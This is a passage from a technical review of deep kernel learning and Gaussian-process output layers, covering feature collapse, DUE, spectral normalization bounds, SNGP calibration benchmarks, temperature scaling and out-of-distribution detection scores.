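Raising the correlation lowers the log determinant by the same amount whether the targets are equal or opposite, but it improves the total only if they are equal. With opposite targets, the kernel variance has to rise from 0.91 to 5 to explain the difference between two supposedly similar examples, and this increase outweighs the smaller determinant.

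Wilson and colleagues also point out that the original argument would apply to an RBF kernel, which can correlate all examples by using a very long length scale. If the log determinant dominated, ordinary GP fits would be nearly straight lines, but they are not.

The reply refutes the claim that the log determinant alone drives training, but it does not show that deep kernels are safe from overfitting. In an ordinary RBF kernel, a long length scale also correlates examples with different targets, which the data-fit term penalises. A network can avoid this penalty because it can move each example separately. If it memorises the training targets, it can arrange the embeddings in order of target value, so that a very smooth function passes through all of them. The examples are then highly correlated and the fit is excellent, but the arrangement may be useless for new inputs.

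Wilson and colleagues report no new experiments, so the observed overfitting also stands. They accept that the marginal likelihood, like any likelihood, can favour models that generalise poorly. They say this can happen through overfitting, when the model does not represent enough uncertainty, or through underfitting, when settings score poorly because they were unlikely to generate the training data, even though the model would predict well with them after learning from that data. They also dispute that minibatches are essential, citing good results with full batches in other work.

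They do not recommend one training scheme for every problem. Their main options are:

- Train an ordinary network, freeze it and fit the GP to its embeddings.
- Train an ordinary network first, then fine-tune it together with the GP on the marginal likelihood.
- Train the network and GP together on the marginal likelihood from the start.
- Replace the marginal likelihood with a conditional version, which scores predictions for some of the training labels after the GP has already seen the others.

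They add that weight decay or a fully Bayesian treatment may help. The conditional marginal likelihood directly measures how well the model predicts from data, whereas the ordinary marginal likelihood also scores predictions made before the model has seen any labels. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the conditional version improved deep kernel learning, especially on small datasets.

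*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (Zakirov and Tkačik, 2025) used a related approach to predict how 86 cells in a mouse retina respond to images. The network was trained on 490 simulated tasks and updated according to its predictions on examples held out from the GP. It was then frozen, and a linear layer and a GP were fitted for each real cell. This gave better predictive probabilities than an ordinary GP. The result supports the use of held-out predictions, but it comes from a regression problem with many related tasks, so it does not settle how to train a single classifier.

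### Feature collapse

The formula with −N/2 applies only to regression. For classification, the marginal likelihood is the probability of a set of discrete labels, so it cannot exceed 1. It still rewards a network for merging examples of the same class.

With 200 training examples in two classes, if the function values at all the examples are independent, the GP prior gives each label a probability of ½, so the marginal likelihood is 2⁻²⁰⁰. If the network instead maps each class to a single point, with the two points far apart, the labels depend on only two function values, which are nearly independent. With a large kernel variance, the marginal likelihood is then about ¼, the probability that both values have the correct sign, however many examples there are.

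The network can merge examples of the same class without losing accuracy, but it may also map unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings. The objective contains only training examples, so it does not penalise a network that maps a picture of a house number onto its embeddings for trucks. The GP would then assign a low variance to the house number.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training data. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. Test accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the familiar test inputs remain correctly separated.

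They also give an informal proof that the marginal likelihood for regression grows without limit as embeddings move together. The proof reuses the step that Wilson and colleagues criticise. With two examples, the result holds as the noise shrinks to zero if the targets are equal, but fails if they are opposite.

### DUE

To limit feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), which combines an inducing-point GP with a network constrained by residual connections and spectral normalization. The residual connections add each block's input to its output, so information about the input can pass through. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

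For CIFAR-10, DUE uses a Wide ResNet with 640 features. It groups the network's embeddings of 1,000 random training images into 10 clusters and uses the cluster centres as the initial inducing points. The initial length scale is the average distance between these embeddings. The network and GP then train together on the ELBO, with no separate first stage.

Ten inducing points, surprisingly few for 50,000 images, worked about as well as 1,000. Accuracy was 95.6 per cent with 10 points and 95.5 per cent with 1,000, and the NLL was 0.187 and 0.180 respectively. One likely reason is that the network gathers each class into a tight cluster, which a single point can summarise. An epoch took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the plain network.

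The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC for separating its test images from SVHN images, averaged over five runs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran all the models themselves.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wide ResNet | 96.2 | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 0.940 | 1 |
| SV-DKL with DUE's constraints | 95.7 | 0.959 | 2 |
| DUE | 95.6 | 0.958 | 1 |
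| Ensemble of five | 96.6 | 0.967 | 5 |

DUE was almost as good as the ensemble at detection, but slightly less accurate than the plain network. Its lead over SNGP is less certain, because Liu and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP on the same two datasets. DUE and SNGP both had an ECE of 1.8 per cent.

DUE has a clearer advantage when the training set is very large. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between training examples was large with 1,000 examples but almost vanished with a million, while DUE's stayed about the same. Enough data can determine the weights of all SNGP's random features, even those that matter mainly inside the gap.

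### Spectral normalization and the distance bound

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization estimates this value, λ, at each training step and compares it with a chosen bound c. If λ is larger than c, the method multiplies the whole matrix by c/λ. For example, with a bound of 6, singular values of 12, 3 and 1 become 6, 1.5 and 0.5.

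Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so the usual method is power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. The weights change only slightly between steps, so one iteration starting from the previous step's vector is usually enough.

The bound on stretching prevents collapse when it is combined with residual connections. The bound alone is not enough, because a network that maps every input to zero satisfies it. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is the block's trainable layers. Suppose g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor α, with α below 1. If the inputs are a distance D apart, g can move them closer together by at most αD, so their outputs are at least (1 − α)D apart. By the same reasoning, the outputs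 are at most (1 + α)D apart.

A network with L − 1 such blocks multiplies these factors. Liu and colleagues therefore obtain the two-sided bound

(1 − α)^(L−1) × input distance ≤ embedding distance ≤ (1 + α)^(L−1) × input distance

A function is bi-Lipschitz if the ratio of output distance to input distance has positive lower and upper bounds. The lower bound rules out complete collapse, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the embedding very far.

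### Where the guarantee fails

The bound weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks it gives:

| α | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

At α = 0.9, two inputs one unit apart could have embeddings only 10⁻¹⁰ apart. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 would make them practically indistinguishable. This is the worst case, and a trained network may preserve distances much better, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

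In practice, the constraint is also much looser than the theorem requires. The lower bound disappears once α reaches 1, because g(x) can then equal −x, and the block maps every input to zero. DUE uses a norm bound of 3, the lowest value that left accuracy largely intact, and the version of SNGP in *probly* uses 6. With two convolutions in a block, a bound of 6 on each means that g could stretch distances by a factor of 36.

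Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a network's features, can stretch them further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found scaling factors of up to about 12 in trained Wide ResNets, and 95 per cent of the channels had a factor above 1. DUE constrains both the convolutions and batch normalization, whereas SNGP constrains only the convolutions.

Even the norm of a convolution is easy to get wrong. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) explains that flattening a convolution's weights into a matrix and normalising that matrix is different from bounding the convolution itself. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with every weight equal to 1/3 has a norm of 1 when flattened into a single row, but when applied to an image of constant brightness, it triples every pixel away from the edges.

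More fundamentally, the theorem requires the inputs and embeddings to have the same number of dimensions, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and DUE's embedding has 640. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever the norm bound. Any image can be changed slightly in some directions with almost no effect on its embedding. Many of these small changes together can lead to a distant image with nearly the same embedding.

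Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network cannot strictly preserve distances when it reduces the number of dimensions. They add that strict preservation is probably undesirable, since a very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input and reduces accuracy. They therefore tune c on validation data.

The choice of distance is another difficulty. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance, which may be unsuitable for high-dimensional data. For images, this is the distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to content. The GP takes embeddings as input to avoid relying on that distance, but if the network preserved it perfectly, distances between embeddings would be an equally poor guide.

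### Preserving coarse image structure

Smith and colleagues suggest another reason the constraint might work. Convolutional networks usually reduce an image's size by keeping, say, every second pixel after a convolution. This preserves coarse shapes and gradual changes in brightness but loses fine detail. For example, reducing an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes this way may leave only the black stripes, which gives the same result as an entirely black image.

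They prove that a residual block with α below 1 preserves distances between blurred versions of two images, provided that the images differ mainly in their coarse structure. Reducing the image size afterwards leaves those differences intact. For the result to cover a whole network, the differences must also be mainly coarse at every layer that reduces the image size, but they could not prove this. They report experiments in which the same pattern appeared under constraints looser than α below 1.

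This is a more plausible account than full distance preservation, but it offers less protection. The network could still give an unfamiliar input an embedding similar to those of the training images if the input differs from them mainly in fine texture.

### Tests of whether distance preservation helps

DUE's main test of the constraints compared GP models with and without them. With the constraints, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for SV-DKL and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the model DUE builds on. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of the architecture.

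Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found an AUROC of 0.964 without spectral normalization and 0.960 with it on the same image task. For text requests in CLINC, however, AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.969 with spectral normalization. The Wide ResNet used for images had residual connections both with and without spectral normalization, so these connections may account for much of DUE's apparent gain on images.

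*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) supports this reading. It attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to residual connections. The combined constraints improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex tasks.

*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) goes further and argues that a tighter upper bound increases collapse, because it concentrates the embeddings around their mean. I find this unconvincing as a general objection, because if all the distances shrink by the same factor, a shorter GP length scale restores the original kernel values. Collapse matters when the network shrinks some distances much more than others.

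More recent results are somewhat more favourable to the constraints. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), which uses an ensemble of output layers instead of a GP, added spectral normalization and a residual connection to a small network trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC for detecting SVHN rose from 0.544 to 0.628, but the gain was modest when the unfamiliar images came from the other five classes. Both SVHN scores are low, and the reported gain again reflects the two changes together.

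In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real inputs from 13 tabular datasets and generated the targets from known random functions, so they could calculate how uncertain a model should be and compare that with the estimates from 17 methods. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest. Most methods' estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than the expected error of the predictions, so they left out the model's systematic errors.

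This ranking is for SNGP as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of the GP layer. It also comes from regression on tabular data, where distances between inputs are usually more meaningful than pixel distances between photographs. Researchers still use the constraint to prevent feature collapse, as in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), which applies it to GPs with several outputs. For image classifiers, there is better evidence that residual connections protect against feature collapse than that spectral normalization does.

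## How much does calibration improve on standard benchmarks?

Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that their method, SNGP, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of ordinary image classifiers by 39 to 72 per cent and left their accuracy almost unchanged. However, they did not test a plain network with temperature scaling, which also corrects overconfidence and needs far less work. The results on corrupted images are better evidence for the GP layer, because a single temperature fitted on clean images applies the same correction to every input.

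### Early hybrids of networks and GPs

*Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) tested three earlier GP classifiers on CIFAR-100 and found all of them miscalibrated. SV-DKL was overconfident, as was a convolutional GP that builds its kernel from image patches and has no neural network. GPDNN, which puts an inducing-point GP on a network's features, was underconfident. Tran and colleagues call the result "perhaps surprising", because researchers had combined networks with GPs partly to get better uncertainty estimates.

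A GP output layer does not account for uncertainty in the embedding, so Tran and colleagues added uncertainty about the rest of the network. They replaced the fully connected layers with a random-feature GP, using a kernel whose random features are ReLU units instead of cosines. They applied Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the convolutional filters and the GP's output weights, so each prediction averages over many versions of the whole model.

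They also applied dropout to GPDNN's filters in the same way. The table compares the two models on the full training sets. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the two ResNets have 30 and 150 convolutional layers.

| Dataset and network | Model | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Random-feature GP | 99.5 | 0.014 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, LeNet | GPDNN | 99.5 | 0.019 | 0.5 |
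| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Random-feature GP | 82.8 | 0.535 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | GPDNN | 82.8 | 0.531 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random-feature GP | 88.9 | 0.344 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | GPDNN | 81.0 | 0.675 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random-feature GP | 64.9 | 1.255 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | GPDNN | 18.0 | 8.606 | 52.7 |

With the small network, GPDNN and the random-feature model performed almost identically once both used dropout. With the deep networks, the random-feature model was much more accurate, and GPDNN failed on CIFAR-100. Depth also made calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, moving from LeNet to the ResNet raised the random-feature model's accuracy by six points but quadrupled its ECE.

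Dropout probably accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. A convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout and no GP performed about as well, and adding the GP improved accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) only marginally in some configurations. Tran and colleagues concluded that GPs cannot correct the miscalibration of convolutional networks.

Results from a GP with no trained network underneath also suggest that the network's weights are a source of the problem. As the layers of a randomly initialised network become wider, the distribution of its outputs approaches a GP with a known kernel. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, used this kernel in a GP classifier with an ordinary softmax. They sampled from its posterior and compared the classifier with a trained convolutional network of the same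 design.

On CIFAR-10, the GP had an ECE of 3.1 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent for the network. The GP was also slightly more accurate, at 60.9 against 57.6 per cent. Tuning the network separately improved its accuracy but left its calibration much the same. Adlam and colleagues infer that the network is poorly calibrated partly because it is trained to a single best set of weights. But both models are far less accurate than the networks in most benchmarks, and the study covered only simple architectures because the sampling was so slow.

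### SNGP's results in 2022

SNGP also ignores uncertainty in the hidden layers, but it uses a different GP approximation and tunes the size of the variance on held-out data. Liu and colleagues tested it with a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the language model BERT on CLINC. All results in the table are theirs, averaged over 10 training runs. "GP layer only" means SNGP without spectral normalization, and the ensemble contains ten plain networks.

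| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 95.8 | 2.8 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-10 | GP layer only | 95.8 | 1.7 | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7 | 1.7 | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.4 | 1.1 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 80.4 | 10.7 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | GP layer only | 80.3 | 3.4 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3 | 3.0 | 0.761 |
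| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 82.5 | 4.1 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 76.2 | 3.2 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet | GP layer only | 76.0 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 76.1 | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 77.9 | 1.7 | 0.857 |
| CLINC | Plain network | 96.5 | 2.4 | 3.559 |
| CLINC | GP layer only | 95.9 | 7.5 | 3.594 |
| CLINC | SNGP | 96.6 | 1.4 | 1.218 |
| CLINC | Deep ensemble | 97.5 | 1.3 | 1.062 |

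SNGP has a lower ECE than the plain network on all four datasets, and a lower ECE than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ensemble still has the best NLL on every dataset, partly because it is more accurate. A single network with Monte Carlo dropout also had a low ECE, 1.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, but it needed ten passes per prediction.

The size of the gain depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100, SNGP improves both ECE and NLL substantially. On ImageNet, it cuts ECE by more than half but lowers NLL by only about 0.01, no more than the reported variation between runs. The plain ResNet-50 was already fairly well calibrated, so correcting its confidence had little effect on the probability it gave to the right class.

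### Which part of SNGP improves calibration?

On image benchmarks, nearly all of the calibration gain comes from the GP layer. Spectral normalization without a GP left ECE at 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, about the same as the plain network. On ImageNet it raised ECE from 3.2 to 7.9 per cent. Adding spectral normalization to the GP layer made no clear difference on CIFAR but lowered ECE slightly on ImageNet, from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent.

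On CLINC, by contrast, ECE fell only when the GP layer and spectral normalization were used together. The GP layer alone raised it from 2.4 to 7.5 per cent, and spectral normalization alone raised it to 3.7 per cent. NLL stayed close to 3.6 with either change alone and fell to 1.2 with both.

Liu and colleagues do not explain this, but differences in training may have contributed. The original BERT recipe ran for 150 epochs, while they trained SNGP for 40 at half the learning rate. Longer training tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the partial versions kept the longer schedule, part of the apparent benefit of combining the two changes comes from stopping earlier.

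The CLINC scores also do not measure calibration in the usual sense. The plain network misclassified only 3.5 per cent of the in-scope requests. Those errors alone could produce an NLL of 3.559 only if each had a loss of about 100, meaning the network gave the correct class a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴. The score probably also includes out-of-scope requests, since Liu and colleagues say they measured calibration on both kinds together. If so, it depends on how the evaluation code labels the out-of-scope requests.

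A fifth test used DNA sequences from 10 known classes of bacteria, with a one-dimensional convolutional network. Here spectral normalization did most of the work:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.4 | 4.9 | 0.487 |
| Spectral normalization only | 85.6 | 2.5 | 0.422 |
| GP layer only | 85.2 | 4.1 | 0.457 |
| SNGP | 85.7 | 1.9 | 0.417 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 87.2 | 1.4 | 0.373 |

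None of this improvement can come from the GP's variance. The tuned kernel amplitude for the DNA task was 0.001, which limits the variance to about 0.002. The mean-field formula therefore divides the logits by less than 1.001, too little to affect the probabilities. SNGP's constraints and random features must have improved calibration here by changing what the network learned.

### Combinations that make calibration worse

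Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles of SNGP models where resources allow, and these had the best NLL on all five tasks. But on two of them the ensemble had a higher ECE than a single SNGP, with 3.9 versus 1.3 per cent on ImageNet and 4.9 versus 1.9 per cent on the DNA task.

Underconfidence accounts for at least some of this. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its top probability can't exceed the average of their top probabilities. Its average confidence is therefore no higher than theirs, while its accuracy is usually higher. The published figures are enough to check the effect:

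- A single SNGP on ImageNet is 76.1 per cent accurate with an ECE of 1.3 per cent. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it is at most 77.4 per cent.
- If the ensemble's members resemble that single model, the ensemble's average confidence is also at most 77.4 per cent.
- The ensemble is 78.1 per cent accurate, so it is underconfident by at least 0.7 points on average.

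The same calculation for the DNA task gives 0.6 points. These are minimum values, and disagreement between members lowers the ensemble's confidence further. An ensemble of plain networks benefits from the same effect because its members start out overconfident. On ImageNet, averaging cut the plain network's ECE from 3.2 to 1.7 per cent.

Similar problems arise elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg report that simply combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration, even though each helps by itself.

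The largest deterioration came from adding Monte Carlo dropout to SNGP on CIFAR-100, which raised ECE from 3.0 to 12.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the combined model was overconfident or underconfident, but underconfidence is much more likely. The plain network was overconfident, with an ECE of 10.7 per cent, and either dropout or SNGP alone reduced this to about 3 per cent by lowering confidence. Combining the two is therefore unlikely to have made the model more overconfident than the plain network.

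The results on corrupted images support this reading. Overconfident models usually become worse calibrated as their accuracy falls, but the ECE of SNGP with dropout fell slightly, from 12.8 to 11.6 per cent. The ECE of IsoMax+, which bases its predictions on distances to class prototypes, also fell, from 66.3 per cent on clean CIFAR-100 images to 45.5 per cent on corrupted ones. Liu and colleagues describe IsoMax+ as underconfident.

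Retuning the kernel amplitude may be a simple remedy. Liu and colleagues did so for ensembles on CIFAR and for AugMix, which trains on distorted and blended copies of each image. For CIFAR-100 they used 7.5 for a single SNGP, 5 for ensembles and 1 with AugMix. They list no separate amplitude for dropout, or for ensembles on ImageNet or the DNA task. Anyone combining SNGP with these methods should therefore retune the amplitude using the combined model's predictions. This may not always be necessary, since SNGP with dropout had an ECE of only 0.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

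### Would temperature scaling do as well?

SNGP's tuned amplitude acts partly like a temperature, so comparing SNGP with an untuned plain network mixes the effect of the GP with the effect of the tuning. Liu and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled plain network, which would separate the two.

How closely the amplitude resembles a temperature depends on how well the network fits its training data. Suppose 1,000 training examples share a feature direction and the kernel variance a² is 20, the value chosen for CIFAR-10. The mean-field formula divides a new input's logits by a number that depends on p, the predicted probability on those training examples. The table shows this number for different values of p.

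| Training probability p | Divisor for a familiar input | Divisor for an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 0.999 | 1.17 | 2.98 |
| 0.9999 | 1.90 | 2.98 |

At p = 0.9, the GP changes the logits only for unfamiliar inputs, which temperature scaling cannot do. At p = 0.9999, it also divides the logits for familiar inputs by almost 2, much as temperature scaling would. Large networks often fit the CIFAR training images almost perfectly, so the last row is probably closest to the published experiments. Test images from the same source as the training data are mostly familiar, so an ordinary calibration test on them is weak evidence of whether the variance is useful.

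Liu and colleagues also tested DUQ-GP, which has a GP output layer but replaces spectral normalization with a penalty on the network's gradients. Its ECE was 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, practically the same as the plain network's. This result also shows that a GP layer does not guarantee better calibration. The published settings include no tuned amplitude for DUQ-GP, which could explain the result, although the gradient penalty may also have contributed.

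Few studies compare a GP or similar layer with a recalibrated plain network, and their results are mixed:

- Tran and colleagues included plain convolutional networks that they recalibrated after training. Their GP model was considerably better overall, but in some configurations the recalibrated networks had a lower ECE.
- The last-layer Gaussian of Lu and colleagues, a close relative of SNGP's output layer, clearly beat temperature scaling in ECE but barely in NLL.
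- The 1.3 per cent ECE that Guo and colleagues reached on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling alone is lower than SNGP's 3.0 per cent, though the networks differ.

These results suggest that temperature scaling would recover most of SNGP's improvement on clean test data from the same source as the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe temperature scaling as a strong baseline that adds almost no overhead. They also cite evidence that the benefit of ensembles looks larger than it is on the usual measures unless every model is recalibrated first, and the same caution applies to GP layers.

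In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly revise the code of a small SNGP for CIFAR-100. They scored each revision by its validation NLL after temperature scaling. This controls for overall confidence, because a revision cannot win merely by shrinking all the logits. The winning revision in every search changed the random features, for example by making them orthogonal or trainable. This suggests that feature design affects the quality of the probabilities beyond its effect on overall confidence. Xu and colleagues compared versions of SNGP only with each other, so their results do not show whether SNGP beats a temperature-scaled plain network.

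### Calibration on corrupted images

Corrupted images are a better test of the GP layer because they differ from the data used to tune the amplitude or temperature. The corrupted versions of CIFAR cover 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. These figures come from the same 2022 experiments.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Plain network | 79.0 | 15.3 | 1.042 |
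| CIFAR-10-C | GP layer only | 79.1 | 10.0 | 0.761 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SNGP | 79.3 | 9.9 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Deep ensemble | 80.4 | 9.2 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Plain network | 55.0 | 25.8 | 2.663 |
| CIFAR-100-C | GP layer only | 55.3 | 5.9 | 1.918 |
| CIFAR-100-C | SNGP | 55.3 | 6.0 | 1.919 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Deep ensemble | 57.6 | 14.6 | 2.078 |
| ImageNet-C | Plain network | 40.5 | 10.3 | 3.21 |
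| ImageNet-C | GP layer only | 41.3 | 4.9 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet-C | SNGP | 41.1 | 4.5 | 3.03 |
| ImageNet-C | Deep ensemble | 44.9 | 4.7 | 2.82 |

On corrupted images, SNGP's ECE is 5 to 20 percentage points lower than the plain network's, a larger gap than on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, SNGP also has a better NLL than the ensemble, although it is less accurate. Spectral normalization again gives almost no improvement over the GP layer alone.

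Temperature scaling would also produce some of this gain. If a network is overconfident on both clean and corrupted images, shrinking all its logits can improve calibration on both. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) states that temperature scaling has no mechanism for improving calibration on shifted data, which is true in the sense that the temperature does not respond to the shift. Adlam and colleagues cite results in which temperature scaling was not robust to shifted data and sometimes made calibration worse.

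A rough estimate from the published CIFAR-100 scores is that temperature scaling would reduce the plain network's gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images from 26 points to about 16, compared with 6 for SNGP. If overconfidence accounts for all of the plain network's ECE, its average confidence was about 91 per cent on clean images and 81 per cent on corrupted ones. For a prediction between two classes, a temperature of 1.65 would reduce 91 per cent to 80 per cent, which matches the clean accuracy, and 81 per cent to 71 per cent.

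This estimate replaces thousands of varied 100-class predictions with one typical two-class prediction, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, it suggests that temperature scaling would account for part of the gain on corrupted images, and the GP layer for a sizeable share. Running the plain network with a fitted temperature on CIFAR-100-C would settle the question and would take very little compute.

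Training on distorted images can help more than changing the output layer. Training with AugMix cut the plain network's ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 15.3 to 3.5 per cent, below SNGP's 9.9 per cent, and raised its accuracy from 79.0 to 87.5 per cent. Adding SNGP to AugMix lowered ECE further, to 2.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE was 13.1 per cent with AugMix alone and 6.4 per cent with the combination. The combination's ECE was no better than that of SNGP by itself, although accuracy rose from 55.3 to 66.4 per cent. AugMix has an advantage in this test because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the corrupted images resemble its training distortions.

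### Tests by other groups

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.8 per cent for SNGP on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 1.7 per cent that Liu and colleagues reported.

GP layers compare less favourably with newer methods. In the 2025 experiments of Mucsányi and colleagues, a last-layer Laplace approximation on an ordinary network had a better NLL than a GP layer on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when both used the softmax. In the 2026 results for full training with SIKA-GP on CIFAR-100, the GP layer brought average confidence closer to accuracy without improving the probabilities as a whole.

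Sources also disagree directly about calibration on shifted data. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass, a family that includes SNGP, are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this work in their 2026 survey and conclude from it that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices. They still rate SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and say that it matches the calibration of a deep ensemble. The 2022 results support that rating for ECE on images, but the ensemble had better NLL on every clean benchmark.

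The gain may also depend on the age of the architecture. Gillis and Trappenberg note that modern architectures are often better calibrated without any correction than the older ones that motivated much of this research. SNGP's largest improvement was on CIFAR-100, where the plain Wide ResNet was badly overconfident. A network that starts with an ECE of 2 or 3 per cent has much less room to improve.

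### Using a GP to recalibrate a finished classifier

A GP can also correct a classifier's confidence after training, without changing its layers. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant T. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel replaced this linear function with a curve drawn from a GP and fitted it to held-out predictions.

A curve can correct errors that a single temperature can't. Suppose a two-class model is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.6, but only 85 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.95. A temperature of 1.7 corrects the confidence of 0.95 to 0.85, but it also lowers the confidence of 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.56. A curve can shrink large logits and leave small ones unchanged. However, a curve needs more held-out data, since one fitted to only a few hundred predictions may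 follow their noise.

This GP takes logits as input instead of embeddings, so its variance is higher where held-out logits were scarce but does not measure distance from the training images. A familiar image and an unfamiliar one with the same logits therefore receive the same corrected probabilities.

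## Does the model recognise inputs unlike its training data?

In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs at least slightly better than an ordinary network in every test they ran. The gain was large for out-of-scope text requests, moderate for pictures of house numbers and close to zero for the hardest image task. Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to SNGP, and simpler scores computed from an ordinary network's embeddings sometimes do as well or better.

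### Four ways to score an input

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers train a classifier only on familiar data, then compute an uncertainty score for every input in a familiar test set and an OOD one. The AUROC is the fraction of familiar–OOD pairs in which the OOD input has the higher uncertainty score. Liu and colleagues normalised the OOD images with the mean and variance of the training images, as deployed software would have to.

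A GP classifier offers several scores:

- The maximum-probability score is 1 minus the largest class probability.
- Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses the probabilities of all classes.
- The GP variance comes straight from the output layer and ignores which class is ahead.
- The Dempster–Shafer score is C / (C + Σ exp(logit)), where the sum runs over the C classes. It is high when all the logits are low.

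The table compares three of them for a classifier with three classes.

| Input | Logits | Largest probability | Entropy | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Maximum probability wrongly ranks the ambiguous input as less like the training data than the unfamiliar one. Entropy ranks them correctly, and the Dempster–Shafer score separates them by a wide margin. Adding 3 to every logit would leave the maximum probability and entropy unchanged but lower the Dempster–Shafer score, because that score also depends on the overall level of the logits. The score therefore suits a GP output layer, whose mean logits return to zero far from the training data.

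The Dempster–Shafer formula has no variance term. If it uses the mean logits without rescaling them by the variance, a good result shows that the GP's mean behaves well away from the training data, but does not test the GP's variance.

### Why a constant factor hardly affects detection

Multiplying every GP variance by 10 keeps the variances in the same order, so the AUROC of the variance score stays the same. But the mean-field formula then divides the logits by larger numbers, which changes the class probabilities and their calibration.

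The maximum probability depends on both the logits and the variance, so its ranking of inputs can shift. In a two-class model, a familiar input could have a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one could have a mean logit of 5 and a variance of 2.

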